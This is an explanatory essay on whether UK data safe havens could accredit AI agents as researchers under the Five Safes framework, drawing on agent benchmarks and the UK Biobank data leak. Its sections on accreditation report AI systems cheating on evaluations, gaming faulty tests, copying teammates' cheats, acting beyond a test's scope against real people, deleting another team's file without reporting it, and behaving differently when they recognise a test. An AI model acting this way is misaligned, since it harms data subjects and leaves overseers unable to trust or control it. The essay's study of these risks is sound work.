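# Whether data safe havens can admit AI agents as researchers

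## Data safe havens and the Five Safes

A data safe haven is a secure computing environment where approved researchers analyse sensitive records, such as hospital notes or tax data. Only checked results may leave it. Most UK havens follow the Five Safes, a framework of five questions about people, projects, settings, data and outputs. The framework was designed with human researchers in mind. AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, can now plan an analysis, write and run the code, read the results and decide what to do next. The question is whether a haven can admit an agent as a researcher under the Five Safes, and whether the people who check results before release can keep up with the agents' output.

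Data safe havens go by several names. Health researchers mostly say "trusted research environment" (TRE), the NHS in England says "secure data environment" (SDE), and statistical offices say "research data centre". "Safe haven" is the Scottish term, but it has also been used more loosely. The UK Health Data Research Alliance, a group of bodies that hold health data, pointed out in its green paper *Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (2020) that some organisations running "data safe havens" still sent datasets out to researchers. The stricter sense matters for AI agents, and it means that the records stay in the haven and researchers analyse them there.

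### Why the records stopped travelling

For a long time, researchers who wanted to study NHS records got a copy of them. They applied, and if the NHS approved their purpose, it sent them a file without names to analyse on their own computers. According to Cancer Research UK (2024), this was still the predominant model in England in August 2024. Researchers were legally required to delete the file when their access ran out, but the NHS could not easily verify that they did.

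The system relied on contracts of this sort and on pseudonymisation, which removes names, addresses and other direct identifiers or replaces them with codes. Goldacre and Morley (2022), in *Better, Broader, Safer*, a review for the health secretary, thought the NHS relied far too heavily on both. A detailed medical record can identify a patient even without a name. Someone who knows a woman's rough age, roughly where she lives and roughly when she had her children, as a colleague or another parent at the school might, can often find the one record that fits and read everything else in it. The risk grows as a dataset covers more of the population in more detail, and as more people hold copies. Contracts also made the officials who had to sign off each transfer nervous and slow, and researchers abandoned many projects while they waited.

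Patients were not reassured either. The care.data programme in 2013 and its successor, GP Data for Planning and Research, in 2021 set out to collect family doctors' records from across England and pass them on in pseudonymised form. Both met widespread objections. By the end of 2021 about three million people had opted out of sharing their records beyond their own practice, which Goldacre and Morley judged enough to damage the data for research. The NHS revived the second programme only by promising that nobody would see detailed national GP data outside a haven.

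Practical reasons probably mattered just as much to universities. According to the Alliance's green paper, European data protection law had exposed institutions to serious financial penalties if they failed to protect the copies they held. Genomes and medical images had also become too large to copy cheaply. The Genomics England haven already held more than 20 petabytes. The arrangement was also known to work, because the SAIL Databank in Wales had for twelve years let people consult data without taking it away.

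The Department of Health and Social Care's *Data access policy update* (2023) then made access through havens the default for research on NHS data in England. The change is gradual and has permanent exceptions, such as clinical trials whose participants agreed to share their data. Copies of the data therefore still circulate, but their number should fall over time.

### One researcher's route through a haven

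Suppose an epidemiologist wants to know whether a common blood-pressure drug makes people over eighty more likely to fall. The details differ between havens, but her route would look much like this.

*Five Safes* (Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, 2016), the fullest early account of the framework, defines "safe people" as the question of whether the data's owner can trust the researcher to use the data appropriately. Health Data Research UK, the national institute for health data science, turned that question into a list of requirements in *Trusted Research Environments* (2020). The epidemiologist must identify herself, name her employer and funders, declare conflicts of interest and disclose her history of handling such data. She takes training in data governance, which can lead to formal accreditation, and signs a binding agreement. The haven keeps a log of her access and can bar her if she breaks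 the rules.

Training protects data more than a signed agreement does. According to Desai and colleagues, most breaches by academics are mistakes, and most of the rest come from people who find a rule inconvenient and evade it. Hardly anyone is trying to identify a patient. Threats of prosecution therefore do little, especially since they knew of no national statistical office that had ever brought a criminal case against a researcher. Researchers take the loss of data access or funding much more seriously. Trainers try to explain why restrictions exist, which works better still because researchers who understand a restriction tend to follow it. Seniority is no substitute for training. Desai and colleagues know of no hard evidence that a job title or a long list of publications indicates a trustworthy researcher, and they report a strong perception among data professionals that senior people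 are, if anything, less trustworthy.

The next test, "safe projects", is whether this use of the data is appropriate, meaning lawful, ethical and of some benefit to the public. According to NHS England's *Transparency Notice*, a dedicated service vets the applicant and the purpose before anyone signs a data sharing agreement. HDR UK also expects patients or other lay people to take part in the decision, and the haven to list the approved project on a public register. The epidemiologist must set out her method in advance, including the software and code she wants to bring in.

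Haven staff then prepare her extract. "Safe data" concerns how much disclosure risk lies in the data itself. For this study she needs ages, prescriptions and hospital admissions, but not names or psychiatric notes. The Health Informatics Centre in Dundee, which runs one of the Scottish havens, gives its users pseudonymised records and limits the extract to what the project needs, according to the University of Dundee's *The Five Safes Framework for Trusted Research Environments (TREs)*. She still receives one row per patient, with enough detail to recognise some of them. The haven accepts that risk because of the other controls around the data.

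She works on the extract from her own desk, through a remote connection that shows her the haven's screen but does not let her save anything from it. This falls under "safe settings", which concerns whether the facility limits unauthorised use. The haven's computers have no open connection to the internet. Files pass in and out through a single controlled gate, the airlock, and the NHS guidelines summarised in the Bennett Institute's *Making TREs the default across the NHS* (2022) require files to be assessed and approved in both directions. Supervision relies mostly on electronic logs. Desai and colleagues remark that nobody regularly watched the cameras even in the old physical data rooms.

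After some weeks she has a table of falls by drug, age band and district, and she files a request to release it. "Safe outputs" concerns whether the results are disclosive, meaning that a reader could learn something from them about an identifiable person. A member of staff reviews the table, which is known as output checking. One cell shows two men over ninety-five in a small rural district, both taking the drug and both in hospital after a fall. Their neighbours could identify them. The checker asks her to merge the top age bands, she does, and the new table goes out through the airlock and into her paper.

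This last check is especially important because the other four Safes no longer apply to a result once it is public, according to Research Data Scotland's explainer *What is the Five Safes framework*. Anyone can then read the result, for any purpose and on any computer, for as long as copies exist. Honest researchers need the check too, because competent, well-meaning people still make mistakes.

### Where the framework came from

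In early 2003 the board of the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistical agency, received a proposal for a virtual data centre where academics could analyse confidential records. The proposal divided the risks into four parts: projects, people, settings and outputs. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) recounts this history. Felix Ritchie also co-wrote the 2016 paper with two others. "Safe data" was added around 2007 so that the scheme could also describe files with some or all of the identifying detail removed. For years the scheme was called the "VML security model", after the ONS's Virtual Microdata Laboratory. The present name came from New Zealand, where someone searched Google for "felix ritchie Five Safes" in 2013.

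The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 set up accreditation along the lines of the Five Safes, health data havens adopted the framework in 2020, and Australia wrote a version of it into federal law in 2022.

In the Five Safes, "safe" refers to a scale. The word has caused trouble throughout because it sounds like a pass mark, as though a haven had to be safe on five separate counts. Desai and colleagues write that "'safety' is a measure, not a state", and borrow a comparison with the sliders on a graphic equaliser. A data owner can push one slider down if others go up. Green and Ritchie illustrate this trade-off with a single dataset released in three ways.

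| Form of release | Projects | People | Settings | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open file on the internet | No control | No control | No control | No control | Very high: full anonymisation |
| Download under licence | Some: online application | Some: licence terms | Some: online guidance | No control | High: little geographical detail, for example |
| Safe haven | High: human review of the application | High: compulsory training | High: isolated environment | High: manual review of every output | Minimal: direct identifiers removed |

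All three can be acceptable. The open file's protection lies entirely in the data itself. The haven can offer very revealing records because the other four controls are strong, so the data provide little protection if one of those controls turns out weaker than the haven's staff supposed.

The five questions are separate only for the purpose of discussion. An ethics committee can settle whether a study is worthwhile without knowing which computer will run it, and that saves everybody time. But the controls affect one another once they are in use. Green and Ritchie put this as a contrast between two formulas. A naive view would have

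$$\text{safe use} = f(\text{people}, \text{setting}),$$

with each term measured by itself and traded off against the other. They think the truth is closer to

$$\text{safe use} = f(\text{people} \mid \text{setting},\ \text{setting} \mid \text{people}),$$

where the bar means "given". How likely a researcher is to slip depends on the computer system, and how well the system protects the data depends on what the researcher has learned. Nobody can put numbers into this function, and Green and Ritchie say so. It does imply that a haven cannot change who is doing the research and assume that its other controls will perform as before.

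Some critics reject the whole framework. In 2020, Culnane and colleagues argued that it treats disclosure risk as fixed over time and not needing reassessment, a critique that reappears in The Living Library's *Not fit for purpose*. Green and Ritchie reply that these critics mistook "safe" for an absolute standard. That seems fair, but it doesn't answer the point about time. A haven can set sensible controls when it approves a project and leave them unchanged while its researchers' tools change completely, and the framework has no rule for when to reassess them.

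### What an AI agent is, and what it disturbs

The UK government's December 2025 *AI Insights* guidance on agentic AI distinguishes agents from older software by who sets the order of the steps. In an ordinary program, a programmer sets the order in advance. An agent has a goal and a set of tools, and its language model selects each step during the work. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, adds that agents can divide a task into parts, check for errors and adjust the plan. They also inherit the faults of language models, including invented facts and wrong answers in a confident tone.

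In research, AI agents mostly work on code. They write it, run it, look for mistakes and fix them with little human input, as Mack Nixon and colleagues at University College London describe in a 2026 post for DARE UK, a British programme on infrastructure for sensitive data. Most people use such agents through a company's cloud service, which is not possible in a haven without internet access. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on local machines, but researchers still need the haven's permission to use one. As of May 2026, UK LLC, a haven for long-running population studies, allowed no pre-trained models through its airlock, though it keeps the policy under review.

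Green and Ritchie found disagreement over whether AI belonged under "people", "settings" or "outputs". They also cited a review that fitted AI models into the existing framework, placing ethical problems under "projects", the training of users and staff under "people", and technical controls under "outputs". In that arrangement, the people are still human, and AI is something they use or make. An agent that plans and runs the study fits less easily, because it does work that an epidemiologist would otherwise do.

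The haven assumed that one named person took every action on the researcher's account. She proved her identity, and the log recorded what she did. If an agent works on her account, the log still records its actions under her name, though she may never have seen them. She also told the haven beforehand what code she would bring in, whereas an agent writes most of its code after it gets access to the data.

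Her pace also mattered, although no rule mentions it. She needed weeks to produce a table that a member of staff could read in one sitting. Desai and colleagues class manual checking as a pure variable cost because each further output takes more staff time. The checking stayed manageable partly because researchers are slow. An agent could try hundreds of versions of the same table overnight, and its supervising researcher, the approved human whose project it works on, could ask to release many of them.

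Training and punishment are even harder to apply to agents. Havens train researchers to care about the reasons for the rules, and rely on the fear of losing access to data or funding to restrain those who do not. An agent's instructions can include the rules, but an agent has no grant or career to lose. A haven can still punish the supervising researcher, who has both, but it would be for a step the agent chose, possibly while the researcher was not watching.

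## Ways an AI agent can do research in a safe haven

An AI agent can work with a haven's data in at least three ways, each of which places different demands on the haven. In assisted use, the agent proposes each step and the supervising researcher reviews it before it runs. A resident agent runs inside the haven, can read individual records and works unattended for long stretches. A remote agent stays outside, sends code in and receives only checked results.

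| | Assisted use | Resident agent | Remote agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question? | The researcher | The researcher sets it, and the agent settles most of the details | The researcher sets it, and the agent settles most of the details |
| Who sees individual records? | The researcher, and the agent if a step returns them | The agent, and the researcher if she looks | Haven staff only |
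| Who runs the code? | The researcher, after reading it | The agent | The haven, when the code arrives |
| Who asks for release? | The researcher | The researcher, often for results the agent picked out | The agent, every time it needs a result |

Suppose the epidemiologist brings an agent into her study of falls. In assisted use, she asks the agent for code to find patients who started the blood-pressure drug. It proposes a query that returns everyone who ever had a prescription, including people ten years into treatment. She notices the error, corrects the query and runs it. The agent reads the result and proposes the next step. The work goes at her pace, and she has read all the code that the log records under her name.

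In some systems, a human reviews the work less often. *Agentic Workflows for Economic Research* (Dawid, Harting and colleagues, 2026) describes seven teams of agents that take a question from first idea to written report, with an economist reviewing each stage. The system runs on local open-weight models and records every step. But a single stage can contain a lot of code, so the review is looser than in assisted use in the strict sense.

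With a resident agent, the epidemiologist might write a page of instructions on Friday afternoon and go home. Over the weekend the agent reads the prescriptions and admissions of every patient in her extract. It makes many of the decisions behind the answer to her question, including what counts as a fall, which patients to leave out and which other medicines to adjust for, and it tries several versions of each. On Monday she finds a set of draft tables and a list of the ones it suggests releasing.

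Lancashire Teaching Hospitals, an NHS trust, has tried something close to this. In *FastOMOP*, Moeller-Grell, Shenzhang and colleagues (2026) built agents that turn plain-English questions into database queries, and tested them on the trust's secure data environment, which covers more than two million patients. By default the agents use an open-weight model on local machines. They answer one question at a time, so a person still directs the research.

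A remote agent never sees a patient's record, so it could use a powerful commercial model in the cloud. It would have to write the falls analysis from descriptions of the tables and perhaps some synthetic data (artificial records in the same layout). The haven runs the code on the real records, and a checker reviews the result before it goes back. If the code fails, someone must also decide whether the error message is safe to return, since it might quote a record. Something therefore has to come out through the airlock each time a remote agent tries its code, whereas a resident agent can test and fix its code inside the haven.

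### A test on British survey data

Most of the work in a study comes before the analysis, in cleaning the records and building usable variables from them. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) calculate that if each study needs three months of this preparation, a thousand projects take about 250 person-years, much of it duplicated work. They built a test, RRBench, to see whether agents running on local open-weight models could do the preparation instead.

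The data came from Next Steps, a study that has followed people in England, born in 1989–90, from age 14 to 32. Experienced researchers had already written code to turn six rounds of the survey into one clean dataset, and a colleague had reviewed the code. Nixon and colleagues divided that job into 20 tasks covering 102 variables, such as sex, body mass index and household income. For each task, the agent received instructions, the raw files and a description of every column. Without human help, it then wrote a script in R, a statistical programming language, ran the script and fixed the errors. Eight models attempted every task three times, and all were small enough to run on a good desktop computer.

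The scoring compared the agent's dataset with the human one, cell by cell. A variable made of categories counted as correct if at least 95% of its cells matched, while a numerical one had to match almost exactly. The overall score was

$$\text{score} = \text{share of variables produced} \times \text{share of those that were correct}.$$

The best model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, produced 99.7% of the variables and got 86.2% of those right, so 85.9% of all the variables were correct. Six of the other models produced nearly as many variables but got more of them wrong. The smallest, Gemma 4 E4B, produced no valid output because it could not reliably format its responses as the agent software required.

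| Model | Variables correct | Tasks with every variable correct | Variables correct with short instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.9% | 75.0% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.7% | 73.3% | 52.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.8% | 60.0% | 60.8% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 74.2% | 60.0% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 73.9% | 61.7% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.1% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 52.6% | 38.3% | 35.9% |
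| Gemma 4 E4B | No valid output | No valid output | No valid output |

The researchers lead with a different figure, 87.9%, which is the average share of each task's variables that Gemma 4 31B got right. In their post for DARE UK, they wrote that the strongest models completed tasks "up to 87.9% of the time". That is too generous, because Gemma completed only three-quarters of the tasks without getting a variable wrong.

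Seven of the models got language and region right in every run and nearly always got sex, ethnicity and body mass index right, but none of them ever completed housing tenure. Body mass index has the same definition everywhere, whereas the survey's housing categories are defined only in its own documentation and change between rounds. The detailed instructions, which spelled out the logic for each variable, also helped a great deal. When Nixon and colleagues gave Gemma only each variable's name and categories, as a busy researcher might, its score fell to 61.4%.

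Much of the shortfall came from how the models coded missing answers, such as whether someone had refused a question or never been asked it. With missing values left out of the comparison, 94.4% of the variables that Gemma produced under detailed instructions were correct. The worst error that Nixon and colleagues describe also involved a missing-value code. Ministral 3 14B gave a group of people with no applicable income the code 1, which stands for a real income, instead of −1. The script ran without a warning and the variable looked normal. In the true data, people in paid work at 19 had incomes £38.64 lower at 32. In Ministral's version, their incomes were £10.60 higher, although the difference was no longer statistically significant.

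Nixon and colleagues call these errors "silent". They expect researchers to have such models draft code for a person to review, which is assisted use. But reading the code may not be enough. Exposing the errors took a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct dataset, which a researcher with a new study would not have. She would have to check the variables themselves, for example by counting the people in each income band before and after the recoding.

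Human researchers make mistakes too. Brodeur and colleagues, whom Nixon and colleagues cite, found coding errors in a quarter of the economics and political science papers they examined. Gemma's data gave exactly the right coefficients in every regression that Nixon and colleagues reran. But the original cleaning scripts are public, so some of the models may have been trained on them. A haven with money for bigger machines could run stronger open-weight models than these, if its rules allowed models.

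### Harder data and more open questions

Hospital records are easier to misinterpret than a well-documented survey. The same drug can appear once as a prescription and again as a dose that a nurse gave on the ward. If the epidemiologist's agent used the ward doses, its query would run without an error message but miss everyone who takes the drug at home.

In *VirtualTrialHarness*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, built artificial databases full of such ambiguities. They asked agents to assemble the right patients for a treatment comparison and report how many were excluded and why. In the three harder databases, agents with only the layout of the tables got none of 144 attempts completely right. Agents that could also search the data dictionary and source documents got none right either. Once they could search written procedures of the kind local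 analysts follow, they succeeded in 60.4% of attempts, and this rose to 95.1% when the software picked out the relevant procedure at each stage. The team designed both the traps and the guidance, so the top figure may be too optimistic. The complete failures without written procedures are a bad sign for remote agents, which can't run their code and see the results as these agents could. If a haven gives outsiders only a data dictionary, their code will probably run but select the wrong patients.

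The Lancashire agents worked with real records. They scored 0.865 out of 1 on 266 questions, and 0.94 on questions about a single medical condition. They scored only 0.50 on questions about a single drug, though there were just 30 of these. A study of a drug and falls would start with that kind of question.

Reproducing whole studies is even harder for agents. In *Can LLM Agents Generate Real-World Evidence?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents the methods of 162 published studies and access to the American hospital database that the studies used. To succeed, an agent had to match the direction and statistical significance of all the main results. The best agent did this for 39.9% of the studies, and the best open-weight model for 30.4%. These models date from 2025, so agents can now do at least this well. One small model put invented patient identifiers into 27 of its patient lists.

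In *ProCARE*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) sort the failures they saw in such studies by the point at which they occur. An agent may pick the wrong field, such as fractures when the question is about falls. Its code may get the order of events or the unit of analysis wrong, by counting falls from before the drug was started or counting admissions instead of patients. Or the analysis may be sound but the write-up may overstate it, by turning a plain comparison of two groups into a claim that the drug causes falls.

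Agents do much better when someone has already made the analytical decisions. For *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues confirmed that nearly all the results in 54 papers could be reproduced, then gave two coding agents the original data and code. Claude Code got 93.4% of 221 tasks right and OpenAI's Codex got 62.1%. In the tests for *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), agents recovered a published study's main conclusions from its methods section alone, but needed the original code to match its exact numbers.

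Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead left nearly every decision to the agent. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, so that no agent could look up the answers, and asked people who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was built for. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for its own running costs and additional credit for experiments.

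The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and close to their own, but the agents dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few detection signals, found none that worked and concluded that none existed, which the grader, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

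More time would probably not have fixed the papers. Both agents left over half of their credit unspent. Their AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. They also lost track of explicit instructions, including the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues did not find that the agents had hidden or faked results. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

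This evidence comes from only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and the work was in machine learning rather than epidemiology. Still, a resident agent with a broad question could easily go wrong in the same way. It might compare a few hundred patients, find no difference in falls, and spend the weekend confirming a result that the sample was too small to support. The epidemiologist would get a weak study, even if the code was competent and the tables were tidy. For now, the evidence favours giving agents well-specified work, with local guidance and a researcher who checks the data as well as the code.

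### Competence and confidentiality

A haven can learn very little from these tests about whether an agent would keep patients' information confidential. The benchmarks compare an agent's results with a reference answer, and a correct answer can still reveal information about individuals. The epidemiologist's first table would get full marks because its numbers are right, even though it shows two men over ninety-five in a small rural district. Ministral's income coefficient was wrong, but releasing it would probably have harmed nobody. The finished product in RRBench is a file with one row per person, which a haven would never release.

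Local models remove one risk, since no records go to an AI company, but they don't affect what an agent puts in a table that its researcher then asks to release. Moeller-Grell and colleagues come closest to testing confidentiality. They sent FastOMOP twenty hostile questions, and a rule-based filter in front of the database stopped all of them. This test measures which queries reach the records, but a permitted query can still return a count of two. To test confidentiality, a haven would have to let an agent carry a study through to its release requests, then count how many of the outputs were disclosive.

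## What "safe people" means for software

Havens have no direct test of whether a researcher, human or AI, would keep patients' information confidential. For people, they rely on accreditation, which gathers indirect evidence that a researcher deserves trust. The ONS scheme is a good one to try on an agent because its requirements are explicit enough to consider one at a time.

### What accreditation certifies

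To use ONS data, the epidemiologist would first have to show that she could do the work, with either a degree at lower second class or above that included a substantial proportion of mathematics or statistics, or three years of quantitative research. She would then take a course on data security, personal responsibility, the Five Safes and statistical disclosure control (methods for judging and reducing the risk that statistics reveal confidential information). After passing the assessment, she would accept a declaration committing her to protect confidentiality. Her name would go on a public register, and after five years she would have to pass the assessment again.

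The scheme also checks the researcher's identity. UK Statistics Authority's *Accredited Researcher* (2019) describes a personal accreditation number and an identity check at the training course. ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics to replace the Research Accreditation Service in April* reported plans for a further ID check to strengthen "safe people". New criteria in ONS's *Digital Economy Act 2017*, a consultation that closed in October 2026, would include identity checks and a list of reasons for withdrawing accreditation, such as breaking a data access agreement or negligently letting a non-accredited person reach identifiable data.

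The degree and the exam are evidence of competence, and the declaration is a statement of intention. The ID check ties both to one person, and the register and the threat of withdrawal expose that person to sanctions.

Evidence of intention is the weakest, since a dishonest applicant can accept a declaration as easily as an honest one. Identity and sanctions make up for this, because someone who has given her real name and could lose her career has a reason to behave well, whatever she intends. With an agent, a haven may get good evidence of competence but very little of intention, identity or exposure to sanctions.

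### Can an agent pass the exam?

An agent could probably pass the ONS assessment today, because the rules are public and language models do well in written exams. A haven could also set a much harder exam than any person would sit, with hundreds of mock tables, each containing a different hidden disclosure problem.

However, passing the exam would be weaker evidence of safe behaviour for an agent than for a person. Most breaches by academics are mistakes, so teaching people the rules removes much of the risk. An agent can know a rule and still break it. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked real people outside the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently attacked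 even when it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. An agent's correct exam answer about small cells is therefore weak evidence that it will merge them in a real table.

A single practical test isn't enough either. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. If an agent breaks a rule in a share $p$ of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ trial runs all look clean is

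$$(1-p)^n.$$

An agent that breaks a rule in nine of every 43 runs would pass a single trial 79% of the time and five in a row 31% of the time. To be 95% confident that it breaks a rule in fewer than 1% of runs, a haven would need about 300 runs without a violation. Running that many trials is feasible with software, which is an advantage over testing people. But the calculation only helps if the agent behaves the same way in the trials as it does at work.

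### Do tests predict conduct?

An AI agent's competence is a poor guide to its conduct. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations. CyberScoop, covering the same work, reported that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and that fewer than half of models called the rule-breaking wrong when a user challenged them. The researchers suspected that the cause was how developers had trained the models. A haven that chose an agent for its skill at cleaning data or reproducing studies would therefore learn little about whether the agent follows rules.

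Tests of conduct do exist. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the job). *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

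| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The OpenAI and Gemini 4 rates come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The other rates come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

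Differences this large make a haven's choice of model important. The seven best scores all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leading models run on the companies' own cloud services. InternetUA lists open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst, so a haven may have to choose between a model it can run on its own systems and one that behaves well.

A good score may also mean only that a model behaves well in tests. When AISI (2026) investigated the July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but more often said that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement should carry over to real work if it came from better training, but it might not if the models had just recognised a test, and we can't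 tell which is true from the score alone.

Human candidates also know when they are sitting an exam, but unlike AI agents, they still have a career to lose afterwards.

More realistic tests might help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated work sessions that none of the models they tested could reliably tell from real ones. That was in April, and newer models may be better at telling the difference. A haven is still well placed to run such tests because it could give an agent synthetic records inside the real environment, with the usual tools and an ordinary-looking project.

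### How an agent's surroundings change its conduct

A realistic test of an agent working alone can still mislead if the agent will later work in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. When working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Once a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too.

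Cheats spread even when a reviewer rejected them. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing them in the record. Adding one sentence to the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, also increased cheating. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

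Agents in a haven could easily end up with a similar record. If several worked on the falls study, they might share a folder of past release requests with the checkers' decisions attached. If a checker had missed a small cell in a table, the folder would show that table as approved. Vaid tested only programming, so it is uncertain whether disclosure mistakes would spread this way, but a haven should test agents with access to such a folder before relying on results from agents tested alone.

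Two of Vaid's findings are more encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Switching to a fresh agent also helped. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%. The choice of model may not be a lasting solution, though. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

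### Identity, copies and updates

The epidemiologist's accreditation number will still refer to the same person in five years. It is harder to decide what an agent's number should refer to.

An accreditation would have to cover an AI agent's instructions and tools as well as its model file. A haven can identify the file exactly with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. *The Controls That Let You Work*, a guide to AI for US government statisticians, recommends such checks to confirm that nobody has tampered with a model. In this narrow sense, a model's identity is easier to verify than a person's. But Vaid's results show that the same file can behave very differently after one extra sentence of instructions, and researchers would want to change the instructions for every project.

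If a haven runs a thousand copies of an approved model, examining each one would make no sense, because they all have the same weights (the numbers that training produced). One set of tests could cover them all, but they would also share any flaw. A thousand human researchers will misunderstand the rules in different ways, and checkers will catch many of their mistakes because they look unusual. But if the model wrongly treats a count of three as safe to release, the same error could turn up in hundreds of projects. Each copy still needs its own identifier in the log so that staff can trace what it did, but the identifier doesn't show whether the copy deserves trust.

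Model updates are a bigger problem for a five-year accreditation. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the new model carried out forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, which shows that a newer version can behave worse. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, got the best score on Gray Swan's cheating test, but that test differs too much from AISI's to show that the model had improved. Approval should therefore lapse with each update until the haven has repeated its tests. An open-weight model stays the same until staff replace it, while a cloud provider may change a model on its own schedule.

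### What would a ban achieve?

Banning an agent would protect the data from that agent, because the haven would stop running it, but the ban would be unlikely to deter anything. The haven could put the threat of a ban in the agent's instructions, but it would work as a reminder, and reminders are unreliable. After a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents in Vaid's teams still cheated when the record had not labelled the earlier cheat, and 82% did when the record showed it as accepted.

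A ban might influence a developer that wanted to sell to the NHS. It would matter less to a developer that gives its model away and may not know which havens use it. It would inconvenience the supervising researcher somewhat, but they could switch to another model the same day. Banning one copy of a model would be pointless, and banning the model itself would interrupt every project that relied on it, so a haven might hesitate to ban it.

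That leaves sanctions on the supervising researcher, which can deter only breaches she could have prevented, for instance by reading a table before asking to release it. The statutory offences raise separate questions, but they too can deter only people.

### The UK Biobank incident

In April 2026 UK Biobank, which holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, discovered that someone other than the person it had vetted had used an account.

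On 14 April an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed to warn that someone was offering UK Biobank participants' data on Xianyu, an online marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff checked more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer individual records. The oversight committee's report, UK Biobank (2026), describes where they came from.

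One listing advertised records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. Staff posed as a buyer, got screenshots from the seller and traced the data to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. According to the project's lead, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's login, exported the data and put it up for sale. The project lead at Tongji Hospital reported that a temporary employee had done much the same, also using a registered researcher's account.

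The other listing remains partly unexplained. Its screenshot showed participant codes issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But the dataset Chao-Yang obtained from the seller had gone to a different project, at the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital.

UK Biobank notified the ICO on 17 April and asked the government for help on 20 April. Alibaba took the listings down, and the committee believes nobody bought the data. On 23 April, UK Biobank suspended its research platform and emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them. It banned the Second Xiangya, Tongji, Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union hospitals and began contacting about 425,000 participants. By 22 May, 158 participants had confirmed they were withdrawing in some form. UK Biobank knows of no case in which anyone has identified a participant from its data without that participant's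 help.

It had "safe people" controls. Staff ran background checks on researchers, screened them against sanctions lists and made them take training. Institutions signed contracts and confirmed every year that everyone with access was registered. These controls did not stop an unregistered person from using a registered colleague's login.

The data could leave because nobody checked the contents of the results that researchers downloaded. Since August 2024, the platform had blocked downloads of the original data files, but researchers could still download their own results. UK Biobank believes the people involved altered the records and then exported them. Its monitoring detected suspicious downloads only afterwards, and its searches for exposed data had missed the listings. It had counted its review of researchers' publications as a "safe outputs" control, but any data would already have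 left by then. It said it would keep the platform closed until it could check outgoing files.

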